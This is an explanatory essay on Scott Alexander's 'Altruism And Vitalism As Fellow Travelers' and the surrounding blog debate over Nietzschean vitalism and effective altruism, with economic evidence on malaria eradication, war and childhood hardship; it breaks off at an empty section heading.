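# Scott Alexander's "Altruism and Vitalism As Fellow Travelers" and the dispute between effective altruists and accelerationists

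## The 2024 exchange and the argument of the essay

The American blogger Scott Alexander published the essay *Altruism And Vitalism As Fellow Travelers* in August 2024. He calls the wish for a happier society altruism and the wish for a stronger one vitalism, and argues that altruists and vitalists should, in nearly every real situation, support the same projects, such as curing diseases and inventing things. Vitalists tend to regard altruists as opponents because, in their view, altruists spend on the sick and the weak what a great civilisation would spend on its own strength.

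Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes under a pen name on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He often writes about effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most. Effective altruists are best known for funding malaria prevention in poor countries, though some work on animal welfare or the risks of advanced AI. Alexander sympathises with them and defends them in the essay. He does not discuss effective accelerationism (e/acc) there. That movement began online in 2022, and its supporters want people to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. He mentions AI only in passing, for instance when he lists "safe AIs" alongside antimalaria drugs as things that future scientists might discover. He directly compares accelerationists with effective altruists in a different essay, "Should The Future Be Human?", from January 2024.

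### Nietzsche's two moralities

Vitalists take much of their vocabulary from the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900). Nietzsche argued that "good" first meant "noble". Ancient aristocrats used it for the strength, health, skill and splendour they admired in themselves, and used "bad" to mean little more than feeble or common. He called this master morality. Slave morality came later, from people who had none of those advantages and who reversed these values, calling strength and pride evil, and humility and care for the weak good. Nietzsche believed that Christianity had made slave morality dominant in Europe, and he feared that this would eventually produce the "Last Man", who wants comfort and attempts nothing. His alternative was the Superman, who creates new values.

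In *Highlights From The Comments On Nietzsche* (2024), a post in which Alexander reprinted and answered readers' comments, a Nietzsche scholar who comments as Hilarius Bookbinder argues that Nietzsche wanted people to leave slave morality behind for something new rather than bring back the old nobles. According to Bookbinder, Nietzsche found the ancient nobles crude and thought that centuries of guilt had permanently changed human psychology.

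Online vitalists are often less careful. The Hedgehog Review's *Vital Signs* follows the career of Costin Alamariu, who wrote *Bronze Age Mindset* and holds that one moral standard applies to ordinary people and another to "the true men who are willing to live in danger". His self-published doctoral thesis on Plato and eugenics reached Amazon's top twenty-five. So vitalism already had a following and a reputation when Alexander took up the term.

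### From "Shut Up About Slave Morality" to the essay

The exchange began with the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who defends utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. (In May 2026 Words That Matter's *Bentham's Bulldog* introduced him as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, due to start a philosophy doctorate at Princeton the following year.) In "Shut Up About Slave Morality", he argued that slave morality is just a rude name for morality. People who sneer at it, he wrote, are sneering at the idea that you should care about others even when you gain nothing by it.

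Walt Bismarck, a right-wing blogger, answered with a defence of master morality. As Alexander reports it, Bismarck compared the final state of an altruistic world to the film *WALL-E*, in which robots wait on hugely overweight humans who do nothing but enjoy themselves. Bismarck also rejected moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *Some Thoughts on Master Morality*, a post by a third blogger, rejects it too, because it holds that morality is whatever a community enforces. But the post disagrees with Bismarck in part. Parents praise kindness aloud, it argues, while they teach ambition through what they expect of their children, and an adult can keep both kindness and ambition.

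Alexander joined the exchange with *Matt Yglesias Considered As The Nietzschean Superman* (2024). He dismissed the right-wing replies to Bulldog as "but I like being bad and cruel" and tried to build a better case against slave morality, warning that he was riffing on Nietzsche, not interpreting him. He objects that slave morality makes people smaller. He borrows the writer Ozy Brennan's observation that if your goals are to take up less space and never to make anyone angry, a corpse will always do better than you. He also describes good as benefits minus harms. Master moralists give too much weight to the benefits and slave moralists too much to the harms, so a slave moralist ranks someone who has never done anything above a reformer who hurt a few people along the way.

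Alexander also sees problems with master morality. The influencer Andrew Tate is strong, rich and driven, but Alexander still wants to be able to feel contempt for him. The novelist Ayn Rand comes closer to what Alexander is looking for, because her heroes compete by building businesses rather than by conquest. But Rand needs a proof that the strongest people have reason to behave peacefully, and Alexander finds her proofs weak, so kindness has to be added separately. He thinks liberal democracy does this half-heartedly, by tolerating wealth and excellence as long as the people who have them can point to some benefit for the worst-off. He treats the journalist Matt Yglesias as a self-conscious spokesman for that compromise.

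Alexander describes effective altruists as people who embrace the compromise with enthusiasm. A billionaire or a brilliant scientist can openly want a glorious destiny if that destiny is, say, ridding the world of malaria. Alexander ends by saying that he wants to be happy so that he can be strong, strong so that he can be helpful, and helpful because it makes him happy. He admits that this loop does not explain what any of it is ultimately for. But it contains the main idea of the later essay, that happiness and strength reinforce each other, so a person can pursue both for a long time without deciding which matters more.

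Bulldog replied that he had few disagreements, since he had not been defending the timid, corpse-like morality that Alexander disliked. Bismarck objected that he did have a morality, though a different one, and that Alexander could not treat his own values as universal and everyone else as uninterested in morality. In *Highlights From The Comments On Nietzsche*, Alexander apologised for the phrase "I like being bad and cruel", which wrongly suggested that Bismarck thought his own views were bad. He kept his position on the substance, arguing that Hitler had a moral system too and that having one does not make it good. But several other readers felt that vitalism deserved a proper hearing, so he wrote *Altruism And Vitalism As Fellow Travelers* to give it one.

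### The definitions and the five overlaps

Alexander defines altruism as trying to "increase happiness and decrease suffering across a society", and vitalism as trying to "increase strength and decrease weakness across a society". He uses "strength" to mean the ability to achieve goals. If two societies are equal in that ability, the one better able to win wars counts as stronger.

Alexander's argument depends heavily on this reading of strength. One of his commenters, Metaphysiocrat, had distinguished two things that people call master morality. Dominance means being above others in a hierarchy, and excellence means being strong, smart and capable. Dominance is zero-sum, since nobody can rise unless somebody else sinks, and it clashes with universal benevolence, the part of so-called slave morality that effective altruists care about. Excellence is compatible with benevolence, and Metaphysiocrat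 thought that effective altruists had plenty of both. Alexander's "ability to achieve goals" is very nearly excellence, and dominance matters only in his tie-breaker about wars. He has therefore picked the version of vitalism that is easiest to reconcile with altruism, and a vitalist who cares about rank may feel that he has left out the main point. Arjun Panickssery raised a related complaint in *Altruism and Vitalism Aren't Fellow Travelers* (2024), arguing that vitalists want to lift up a certain type of person and are not concerned with the total amount of strength in the population.

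If one accepts the definitions, the overlap is large. The most convincing of Alexander's five examples are curing disease, increasing wealth and advancing technology. The first two make a society both happier and stronger, and the third gives it more ways to please its people and to win its conflicts. These examples are convincing because health, money and know-how are useful for almost any purpose, so people with quite different purposes will all want them.

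Saving lives is altruistic by definition. It usually serves vitalism as well, because people achieve more of their goals if they stay alive, and a country that has lost fewer people can field a bigger army. Alexander allows for exceptions on both sides. Keeping someone alive who wants to die may not be altruistic, and a vitalist gains nothing from saving people who are, in his phrase, "useless parasites". The second exception is broad, since some vitalists would apply that description to a great many people.

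The fifth example, winning wars, is vitalist by definition, and it is the weakest of the five. Alexander says that an altruist can welcome victory too if their country is in the right, because the victory will then make the world better. But both definitions refer to "a society", while the test here is whether *the world* gains. A war of plunder could make the winning society happier and stronger without making the world better. Effective altruists also count the losers' suffering, so they can join vitalists in welcoming victory only when the war is just, while vitalists can welcome it in unjust wars too.

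Alexander's general argument is that people like to be powerful and to win, so making them stronger makes them happier, and that satisfying people's preferences makes them more powerful. The first half is plausible as a rule of thumb. The second is weaker, because getting what you want is different from becoming better able to get it. Someone who wants a quiet afternoon and gets one is happier but no stronger. People who agree about which things are good can also disagree about how much to spend on each, and for whom. Alexander does not deny this. He says that if he were a vitalist, he might have slightly different priorities from the effective altruists but would still count them as "99%-allies".

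### The argument about extreme cases

Bismarck's *WALL-E* comparison concerns where altruism leads if people pursue it without limit and have the technology to do so. Alexander calls this territory "Extremistan", a word he takes from the essayist Nassim Taleb. He grants that altruism and vitalism diverge there, but replies that each also splits into versions that conflict with one another.

He starts with altruism. Suppose that it means creating as much happiness as possible, ignore every side effect, and carry on to infinity. The result may well be a population of very fat people on heroin drips. (With the drips in place, he remarks, one could at least add Ozempic.)

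The same reasoning applies to vitalism. If it means building as many tanks as possible, its followers will soon be bulldozing cathedrals for factory space, sending children to the iron mines and making scientists serve as gunners. A vitalist may protest that the goal was to overcome challenges, not to build weapons. But the *WALL-E* robots could meet that goal by putting everyone on testosterone and whipping them for twenty hours a day until they lift 0.01 kg more than their previous best. If the goal was beauty, a robot in the Andromeda galaxy could meet it by making a billion superb marble statues a second, long after the last human has died.

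Alexander acknowledges that nobody believes in these versions of vitalism. Vitalists picture a flourishing society with plenty of heroism, and any formula drawn from that picture becomes grotesque when taken to infinity. Altruists also start from a picture, of a society without sickness or poverty, and "minimize suffering" only describes one way towards it. Followed literally and forever, that formula also leads somewhere strange, which Alexander calls "a problem with infinity" rather than with altruism. For example, an empty world would satisfy it perfectly because it contains no suffering, though the same world would do poorly on the formula that produced the drips.

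Alexander therefore argues that critics such as Bismarck make an unfair comparison. They hold altruists to an exact formula and extend it to infinity, but leave vitalism vague and finite, which makes vitalism look better. The charge seems right, at least against the *WALL-E* comparison as Alexander reports it. A vitalist could answer that effective altruists invite the strict treatment because they like to calculate. But a rule for choosing between charities this year is not a plan for the end of history, and it would be odd to penalise people for making that rule specific.

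Alexander next considers second-order effects, the further consequences of an action beyond its immediate result. Even someone who cares only about tanks has reason to want happy families, who raise the next generation of tank builders, and theoretical scientists, whose work may prove useful for tanks. That person also has reason to keep the cathedrals if they inspire awe of a God who commands the building of tanks. Similarly, an altruist who cares only about suffering has reason to want more than hospitals and malaria drugs, because hospitals need well-adjusted staff and somebody has to discover the next malaria drug. Alexander concludes that either goal produces "a recognizable society with most good things" as long as there is technology left to discover and there are children left to raise.

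This is a better argument than the one about infinity because it gives a reason why the nightmares do not arrive early. Families and scholarship survive under both goals, but the argument does not show that they survive to the same extent or on equally good terms. A ruler who values scientists only for building tanks will keep only as many as the tanks require, and will treat them only as well as their output requires.

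The protection would also end once people had invented everything there is to invent and robots worked without needing inspiration, because families and scientists would no longer be useful to either project. Alexander acknowledges this and calls his own answer "kind of a patch". He says people would ideally have a moral philosophy that still worked in a world of completed technology and unlimited robots, but he thinks no existing philosophy does, and that vitalism does no better than altruism. He also concedes that some altruists would accept the heroin-drip world as a success, and he is unsure whether he is one of them. He would choose endless bliss over pointless wars fought for the sake of being strong, but he is "holding out for something better than either".

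If altruism and vitalism both go wrong at the extremes, then the extremes give nobody a reason to prefer vitalism, and the *WALL-E* comparison fails as an argument for Bismarck's side. Alexander also concludes that people should mostly concentrate on ordinary cases, and he adds that he suspects those who dwell on extreme ones of looking for excuses for cruelty. That conclusion does not follow from the shared failure. Even if both views handle an extreme case equally badly, someone who faces one still needs to work out what to do.

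The two bad endings can also both be failures without being equally bad. Alexander himself prefers the bliss to the wars. A vitalist might well prefer the wars, and no amount of cooperation over vaccines or economic growth would remove that disagreement about ends.

Alexander needs a reason to think that the extreme cases can wait. The second-order effects provide one as long as progress continues, and that is probably enough for most decisions about charity or public health. At the end of the essay he proposes to leave "the terminal differences for after the Singularity", the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence changes the world beyond prediction. He jokingly dates the arrival of the "far future" to 2045. But if the choices people make while technology is still improving also determine what it will be used for afterwards, they have to argue about ends before the Singularity.

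## Malaria, war and hardship as tests of the overlap

Alexander's claim about ordinary situations depends on facts researchers can check. In *Altruism And Vitalism As Fellow Travelers*, he answers vitalists who think the two goals already conflict. Some say malaria charities waste money on weak people in countries that cannot look after themselves. Others say that war makes societies creative, or that suffering makes people great.

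### Malaria

Some vitalists call malaria charity "dysgenic", meaning it preserves bad genes. Alexander replies that the typical victim is three or four years old and dies because a young child's immune system has not yet developed, which is no sign of bad genes. He also calculates that if $4,000 saves a Kenyan who earns the average of $2,000 a year for thirty years, the donor has added $60,000 to world output, a net gain of $56,000. He thinks the same money could probably add less in rich countries, where people earn more but saving them costs far more.

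The sum treats the thirty years of earnings as if they began at once and were all worth the same. But a child of three will not start work for about fifteen years, and $2,000 in the distant future is worth less than $2,000 today, which somebody could invest in the meantime. Economists therefore discount future payments. At a yearly discount rate of r, the child's earnings are worth this much today:

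2,000 × [1 − (1 + r)⁻³⁰] / r × (1 + r)⁻¹⁵

At 4% a year that comes to about $19,200, a net gain of $15,200, but at 10% it is only about $4,500, a net gain of $500. A vitalist who could otherwise invest the money in a business that earns 10% should use the higher rate.

The gain also has to be weighed against the cost of saving a life. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), a list from a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective charities, gives an average of $4,000 per life saved for seasonal malaria medicine and $5,500 for mosquito nets. At $5,500, the net gain is still about $13,700 with a 4% discount rate, but it becomes a loss of about $1,000 with a 10% rate. All these estimates of the gain are too low in assuming that Kenyan incomes never grow, and too high in assuming that every rescued child lives and works into their forties.

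Total output can also rise while output per person falls. Suppose a country of 100 people produces $200,000 a year. If one more child survives, output per person drops from $2,000 to about $1,980, and it recovers fully only if the child grows up to produce as much as everybody else. Alexander calculates only total output. A vitalist thinking about armies may accept this, since a bigger economy can pay for more soldiers, but one who wants each person to be more capable will care more about output per person.

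Acemoglu and Johnson (2007), in *Disease and Development*, studied how longer lives affected population and economic output after penicillin, DDT and other innovations spread around the world from the 1940s. Rich countries can afford better health, so a simple correlation between health and wealth would not show that health makes countries richer. The two economists instead used each country's death rates from fifteen diseases around 1940 to predict how much the new methods would lengthen lives there. Each 1% rise in life expectancy increased the population by about 1.7% to 2% over the next 40 to 60 years. They found no statistically significant effect on total output, though their margin of error was wide enough to include a sizeable one. Output per person fell in countries with larger health gains relative to those with smaller gains.

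They explain this by pointing out that more people had to share the same land and, at first, the same buildings and machines. In their model, if the stock of buildings and machines stays fixed, a 1% rise in life expectancy changes income per person by this percentage:

α(γ + η) − (1 − α)λ

Here α is labour's share of output, γ + η is the percentage by which better health raises each worker's productivity and skill, and λ is the percentage by which it raises the population. If α is 0.6 and λ is 1.7, productivity and skill have to rise by more than 1.1% to keep income per person from falling. Once people have built enough new machines for the larger population, only land is still scarce. If land accounts for a tenth of output, the necessary rise falls to about 0.3%. So the same health campaign can make people poorer for a generation and richer later.

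Bloom, Canning and Fink (2009), in *Disease and Development Revisited*, reanalysed the same 47 countries and objected that the comparison was unfair because the countries that gained most from the new medicine were the sickest in 1940, and a sick population may hold back growth for decades. When they allowed for each country's initial health and income, the effect of longer lives on income became positive.

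Acemoglu and Johnson (2014) replied, in a paper also called *Disease and Development*, that health in 1940 and later health gains are too closely linked for this method to separate their effects. They controlled for life expectancy in 1900 instead and still found no positive effect. Originally, a 1% rise in life expectancy went with a 1.3% fall in income per person between 1940 and 1980. In the simplest of the new versions, the fall was only 0.1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the estimate for 1940 to 2000 remained clearly negative. There is therefore stronger evidence that longer lives do not quickly make people richer than that they make people poorer.

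Those studies cover many diseases at once, but *When Does Improving Health Raise GDP?* (Ashraf, Lester and Weil, 2009) simulates the end of malaria alone in Zambia. In its model, income per person first falls by almost 1.5%, takes about forty years to recover, and ends up 2% higher. The population ends up about 5% larger, so total output rises by roughly 7%. Ending tuberculosis raises income per person immediately, because tuberculosis mostly kills adults of working age. A vitalist who wants growth soon might therefore put tuberculosis first, even where an altruist could save more lives by fighting malaria. Ashraf, Lester and Weil advise health campaigners to "rely on humanitarian rather than economic arguments".

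Kim (2025), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Malaria Eradication in Sub-Saharan Africa*, is more optimistic. Kim's model lets parents change how many children they have and how long they keep them in school. Kim fitted it to a bed-net campaign in Tanzania, which gave children an average of 0.56 more years of schooling and reduced women's fertility by 9.4%. In the model, ending malaria eventually raises income per person by 6.8%. Most of the gain comes from preventing the damage that malaria can do to surviving children's ability to learn. If a campaign prevented the deaths but not this damage, income per person would fall by 0.4%.

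*Malaria Eradication in the Americas* (Bleakley 2008) adds evidence from real adults. It uses census records to compare people born before and after eradication campaigns in the southern United States in the 1920s and in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico in the 1950s. People born after the campaigns in the worst-affected areas gained more income than people born in the least affected ones, by about 12% in the United States and up to 40% in Latin America. GiveWell's *Revisiting the evidence on malaria eradication in the Americas* describes a re-examination that mostly supports the paper's key findings.

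Africa may be different, because its main strain of malaria often kills, while the strains common in the Americas seldom do. Brookings' *Having your cake and eating it too*, an article about Uganda, explains that where malaria kills, eradication saves more poor children. These children tend to get less schooling and earn less later, which could lower average earnings.

Alexander's calculation also leaves out most of the people who benefit. GiveWell estimates that protecting one child with seasonal malaria medicine costs about $7, so the $4,000 spent to save one life protects roughly 570 children. If Kim and Bleakley are right, the survivors among them could add more to a country's strength than the one child he counts.

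Malaria work therefore serves both goals, but the altruist gets the benefit at once, while a vitalist who cares about strength per person may have to wait decades. Alexander admits that malaria treatment is probably not the fastest route to economic growth. Effective altruists favour it, he says, because it is well studied and can absorb almost unlimited money. (GiveWell aims to grant at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 through 2032.) He challenges vitalists to name something better that is equally proven and can operate on the same scale. Tuberculosis treatment might be a candidate, and altruists would welcome funding for that too.

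### War

In the film *The Third Man*, Orson Welles's character says that thirty years of war and murder under the Borgias gave Italy Michelangelo, Leonardo and the Renaissance, while five hundred years of peace and democracy gave Switzerland the cuckoo clock. If he is right, vitalists should want more conflict, while altruists should want less. Alexander replies by comparing America with Iraq. America has been at peace at home since the Second World War and has produced the internet, the laser and the moon landing. Iraq has had about eight major wars in the same period and, Alexander argues, has no comparable achievements to show for them.

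Two countries are too few to settle the matter, as Alexander more or less admits. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses economic records from 60 countries going back to 1870 and maps 1,737 battles to establish where each war took place. In a country that has a war of average intensity on its own soil, output falls by almost 10% relative to its earlier trend and prices rise by about 20%. Productivity also drops, and the courts and the press become less free. Because a failing economy can itself lead to war, the economists also looked separately at wars between states, leaving out six with short-term economic motives, and found much the same results.

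But their work also exposes a flaw in Alexander's example. They found no fall in output in countries that fought abroad, presumably because military spending made up for the damage. America has fought repeatedly since 1945, nearly always abroad, whereas Iraq has had armies fighting across its own territory. The comparison is therefore good evidence that war harms the country where it is fought, but poor evidence that it harms a country fighting elsewhere.

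Alexander expects both Russia and Ukraine to fall further behind until their war ends. His forecast is more likely to hold for Ukraine, where most of the fighting has been. An estimate based on an earlier version of Federle's work, reported by the German science news service idw, put Ukraine's losses by 2026 at about $120 billion of output and more than $950 billion of buildings, equipment and other capital. The average for countries fighting abroad gives less reason to expect a collapse in Russia. But output is an imperfect guide to how people are doing. Federle and colleagues point out that it can rise during a war because the government has mobilised workers, even while people's lives get worse.

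The cuckoo clock speech is about creativity, however, and Alexander's critics can say that the American military paid for much of what is on his list. The internet grew out of a Defense Department network, and the Cold War drove the race to the moon. Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued over each invention. One who sided with peace conceded the moon landing and called the microwave oven a draw, since its key component was largely a wartime invention, but counted the laser and the Human Genome Project as civilian achievements. This reader also argued that military secrecy had held computing back. Researchers in secret British laboratories, for instance, invented much of modern cryptography, and outsiders had to reinvent it.

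The best example for the other side may be the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which led a wide-ranging American research effort during the Second World War. Gross and Sampat write in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that its technologies and medical treatments helped win the war and then transformed civilian life. This is good evidence that scientists can achieve a lot when a government gives them money and urgent problems. It is weaker evidence that war itself is beneficial, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have discovered with the same money in peacetime.

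Alexander accepts that some kinds of conflict are useful, including capitalism. He thinks Cold War rivalry produced some good work along with trillions of dollars of waste. But he notes that Bell Labs, one of the most productive laboratories in history, belonged to a monopoly. He would like altruists and vitalists to work out together which arrangements produce the most progress without anyone "getting nuked".

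Alexander also concedes that the parts of Britain and Japan that suffered the worst bombing may now be better off for it, because people could rebuild them from scratch. Even if this is true, it does little for the case for war, since cities can build new roads and sewers without being bombed. Bombers also often targeted ports, factories and big cities, which might have been richer today anyway. And a bombed district may have grown by attracting money and people that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, so it could gain while the country as a whole lost.

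Alexander suspects that the vitalists who speak up for war want to look tough, and that war suits the purpose because it is so hard to defend. He thinks altruists make the same mistake when they try to look compassionate by campaigning for clemency for serial murderers. He may be right about some of these people's motives, but their arguments could still be sound.

The economic evidence is a better answer, at least for wars at home, which altruists and vitalists both have good reason to avoid. They still disagree over unjust wars, since a war abroad may do the attacker little harm.

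### Hardship

Some vitalists also say that suffering builds character or sparks greatness. Alexander responds by listing people who he says had great childhoods: Bill Gates, Steve Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg, Caesar, Napoleon, Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann. He adds that millions of poor people and war victims have suffered terribly without much benefit, and that if success were proportional to suffering, refugees from Gaza would take all the places at the best colleges.

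The list shows that a person can achieve great things without a miserable childhood, but not whether hardship makes success more or less likely, because Alexander chose the names from among people who had already succeeded. Finding out would require comparing how many children did well in two large groups, one with harder lives than the other. Even then, happy childhoods often come with money, good schools and useful contacts, which could hide any benefit of hardship. The refugees' outcomes are also hard to attribute to suffering alone, because war takes away their schools and savings too.

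Alexander's other example is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic mutation. By his account she feels no pain, anxiety or fear, nor any other negative emotion, and yet she has been a successful wife, mother and teacher whom people like and consider excellent at her job. Her life is awkward for anyone who thinks that people need to suffer in order to become responsible adults. But she is only one person, and Alexander concedes that she may not have achieved greatness, which is what these vitalists care about. (He adds that he once talked to someone impressive, whom he does not name, who seems to have a milder form of the condition.)

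Her case also shows that suffering and difficulty are different things. Cameron presumably had to learn to teach and deal with unruly classes like anyone else, but she did not feel bad while doing it. A vitalist who admires people for overcoming challenges could therefore want a life full of challenges and still see no value in the misery that often comes with them.

Bleakley's malaria research is a better test of one kind of hardship than the list of famous people, because it has a comparison group. If suffering repeated fevers and anaemia in childhood toughened people in a way that helped them later, the generation that escaped them should have done worse, but it earned more. The result may not apply to a demanding coach or a strict school, since malaria harms the body and keeps children out of class, and no sensible vitalist recommends it as training.

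Alexander accepts that some degree of spoiling can "mess someone up", but thinks it takes more than Zuckerberg got growing up with two loving parents, an upper-class suburb and a private school. If altruists could give every child an upbringing like that, he says, vitalists would have nothing to complain about. He also thinks both sides should want to know which experiences make people resilient and ambitious.

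So the two sides have little to argue about on disease, hunger and war, because these obviously harm children and nobody has shown that they bring a compensating benefit. Milder hardships are a more open question. If a rather harsh education made adults more capable but no happier, vitalists would want it for every child, while altruists would have to ask whether what those adults later did for other people justified the unhappiness it caused.

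## Whether to help the gifted or everyone

Panickssery rejects the assumption that vitalists want people in general to be stronger, which underlies most of the arguments about malaria, war and hardship. In his August 2024 reply to Alexander, titled *Altruism and Nietzscheanism Aren't Fellow Travelers* on his own blog, he argues that vitalists and altruists disagree even about ordinary political questions such as schooling, taxes and welfare.

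### Panickssery's higher type

Panickssery defines vitalism as lifting up, or at least not impeding, "the highest type of person", by which he chiefly means the creative genius. Mostly this means leaving geniuses alone. He thinks others should not tell them that their suffering is bad, or relieve it if that might interrupt their work. He also thinks others should not use moral pressure or taxes to make them altruistic, since that could distract them from their obsessions.

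Panickssery bases this on the philosopher Brian Leiter's reading of Nietzsche, which he summarised in an earlier post, *Nietzsche's Morality in Plain English*. On this reading, people have a largely fixed physical and psychological make-up that limits what kind of life suits them, so a morality that suits most people can harm the few who are capable of great things. Nietzsche's favourite examples of such people were Goethe, Beethoven, Napoleon and himself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy*, which draws heavily on Leiter's work. But according to the entry, Nietzsche had no systematic views about the state and wanted to change how gifted people think, not how governments work. The policies in Panickssery's reply are therefore his own extension of Nietzsche.

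For an extreme version of vitalism, Panickssery replaces Alexander's tank factories with a Sparta-like society in which a test decides which 10% of people are citizens and which 90% are slaves. The citizens write poetry or do whatever they like, and the slaves have to stay out of their way. This is a harder case for Alexander than the tanks, because nobody wants endless tanks, while Panickssery's citizens have the life that his kind of vitalist wants for them. Even so, such a vitalist should hesitate, because any genius the test misses becomes a slave. Until somebody invents a very good test, there is a vitalist case for treating the other 90% well.

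Panickssery's present-day examples are milder. A government could give the most gifted children more educational resources and, later in life, tax breaks. Alternatively, it could keep them poor and stop them from socialising, so that comfort does not end their art. It could also spend less on the poorest and least healthy. Most American federal spending, he points out, goes on social services and insurance for the sick, the poor and the elderly. The tax breaks and the enforced poverty conflict, so a vitalist would first have to find out whether money helps or ruins geniuses.

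Nietzsche's own argument has a similar gap. If a composer needs to suffer to do what matters most to them, an altruist could make an exception and let them suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Nietzsche's behalf that the harm comes from the surrounding culture. In a society that always treats suffering as bad and comfort as good, a potential Beethoven will learn to chase comfort. This may be true, but neither examples of great artists who suffered nor Alexander's list of happy childhoods can settle whether it is.

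One reader asked Panickssery why, if these people are so great, paying ordinary taxes would hurt them. Another, from a country that had grown much richer since their parents' generation, argued that health and economic growth allow more people to realise exceptional talent, perhaps 10 to 100 in a million instead of one. A richer country can also afford more scholarships and more programmes for gifted children, and this reader had won a scholarship to study abroad. The numbers are guesses, but the idea fits the evidence that malaria damages children's ability to learn. The reader goes too far in concluding that there is no trade-off in the long run, because a government still has to divide this year's budget between things like gifted programmes and nursing homes.

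Panickssery thinks the two views could be reconciled only if the vitalist belief that only some people produce value matched a factual claim that an altruist could defend, for instance that some people can advance humanity while the rest can only get in the way. Otherwise, he says, the vitalist's fear that life is meaningless unless a few geniuses redeem it will always seem ridiculous to a utilitarian. But this condition is stricter than necessary, because an altruist can support extra spending on the gifted without thinking that everybody else gets in the way, as long as the gifted do enough good for other people.

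### Chappell's perfectionist

While writing his essay, Alexander found that the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell had already made some similar points in "The Nietzschean Challenge to Effective Altruism". Playing devil's advocate, Chappell asks whether effective altruists are wrong about what makes a life good. He sets their concern with happiness and suffering against perfectionism, the view that human excellence or achievement matters most.

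Chappell takes his reading of Nietzsche from another philosopher, Andrew Huddleston, whose *Consecration to Culture* (2014) argues that Nietzsche thought ordinary people could live worthwhile lives too. On this reading, nobody is born with worth, but people can earn it by serving a great culture as well as by creating one. Nietzsche would therefore think it better to haul stones for Chartres cathedral or sweep Beethoven's floor than to live comfortably in a decadent society. Chappell sees a resemblance to effective altruists, who credit donors as well as charity workers.

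Huddleston explains Nietzsche's view without recommending it, and other scholars read Nietzsche differently. According to a review of Huddleston's later book, *Nietzsche on the Decadence and Flourishing of Culture*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, some think that after the early 1870s Nietzsche cared less about culture as a whole and more about a few great individuals. That reading is closer to Panickssery's view. In *The Moralization of Nietzsche*, Farmer (2022) objects to the idea that servitude is good for the servants. Nietzsche wrote that a healthy aristocracy accepts "the sacrifice of untold human beings", and Farmer thinks he meant a real sacrifice. Whatever Nietzsche meant, labourers who are told that hauling stones for a cathedral is in their own best interest have good reason to doubt that they are the ones who benefit.

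Chappell's perfectionists would agree with effective altruists that we should prevent human extinction and that fewer children should die or grow up too poor to develop their abilities. But he describes four practical differences. Perfectionists would invest heavily in a worldwide search for missing Beethovens and Einsteins, and would see little point in making people healthier without also developing their abilities. They would care much less about animal welfare. They would give opera houses and museums at least enough money to keep the most valuable ones going, whereas effective altruists have often dismissed such giving. They would share many effective altruists' concern for the long-term future, but would worry more about a comfortable future in which nobody achieves anything.

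He also suggests that raising one very good composer to Beethoven's level might be worth more than raising many bad composers to mediocrity. A perfectionist who believed this would spend most of their money on a few people. Altruists have a reason to spread money more widely, because an extra $1,000 usually does more for a poor person's well-being than for a rich person's.

Chappell rejects this kind of perfectionism. He finds its indifference to suffering unbelievable and calls its implications for animals appalling. But he agrees with perfectionists that a future in which people do nothing but enjoy artificial pleasure would be a poor one. Since nobody can be sure which moral theory is correct, he recommends aiming for a future in which people are "both happy and excellent".

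One of Chappell's readers objected that relieving suffering can be a great cultural achievement. The campaign that ended smallpox required medical advances, difficult logistics and worldwide cooperation, and the reader ranked it among the peak human achievements of the twentieth century. Chappell called this an excellent point. The argument gives perfectionists a reason to support an ambitious plan to eradicate malaria, but they would value the feat as well as, or instead of, the lives it saved. Handing out the ten-millionth mosquito net may save as many lives as handing out the first, but it is hardly a new achievement, so a perfectionist might lose interest long before an altruist did.

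### What $1 million could buy

An invented example shows how much depends on whose lives count. Suppose a donor has $1 million. At $4,000 per life, the donor could save 250 children from malaria, and suppose that 1 in every 100,000 such children grows up to be exceptional. Alternatively, the donor could fund a talent search with a 1% chance of finding one exceptional person who would otherwise have achieved nothing remarkable. The expected number of exceptional people is:

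- Saving children: 250 × 1/100,000 = 0.0025
- Talent search: 1 × 1/100 = 0.01

The search is four times better if only exceptional people count, but far worse if every life counts equally, because it saves nobody and probably won't find anyone.

The vitalist result depends heavily on the guess about how rare exceptional people are. At 1 in 25,000, the two options are equal. At 1 in 10,000, the top of the range Panickssery's reader suggested, saving the children produces 0.025 exceptional people, two and a half times as many as the search. At that rate, someone who cares only about exceptional people might do best to buy mosquito nets.

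Most people would give some weight to both considerations. Let W be the extra value of an exceptional person, measured in ordinary lives saved. The children are then worth 250 + 0.0025W and the search is worth 0.01W, so the search is better if:

W > 250 / 0.0075 ≈ 33,000

An altruist could accept a number that large. A scientist whose vaccine saves 50,000 lives is above the threshold on purely altruistic grounds, and an altruist who expected the search to find such scientists would fund it alongside the vitalist. That expectation is a weaker and more believable version of the factual claim Panickssery asks for. The two would still disagree about a search for poets, because the vitalist could set W by how great the poems were, while the altruist would have to ask how much good they did for their readers.

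### Excellence and dominance

These disagreements are about money and are much milder than a disagreement about who should rule. Metaphysiocrat's distinction between excellence and dominance, from *Highlights From The Comments On Nietzsche*, helps show which vitalists can work with altruists. A vitalist who wants as many people as possible to be excellent will agree with altruists about most things. Chappell's perfectionist, who wants the highest possible excellence, competes with altruists for funding but does not need anyone else to fail. But someone who wants dominance has no reason to welcome a policy that makes everyone more capable.

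The citizens of Panickssery's Sparta want to be left alone to write poetry, which sounds like excellence, but they get their freedom by dominating nine-tenths of the population. Metaphysiocrat values excellence but would still oppose this. Metaphysiocrat also defends a practice that the anthropologist Christopher Boehm described in foraging societies, where people join together to restrain anyone who becomes too powerful. Nietzscheans tend to call this slave morality too, but Metaphysiocrat replies that its basic idea is that it is bad to be a slave.

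Metaphysiocrat also thinks Nietzscheans dislike universal benevolence because it gives the weak a claim on the strong. Taxation is such a claim, so Panickssery's vitalists could get along with altruists who give away their own money and still fight them over a welfare budget that everyone has to pay for.

### Pretending to really try

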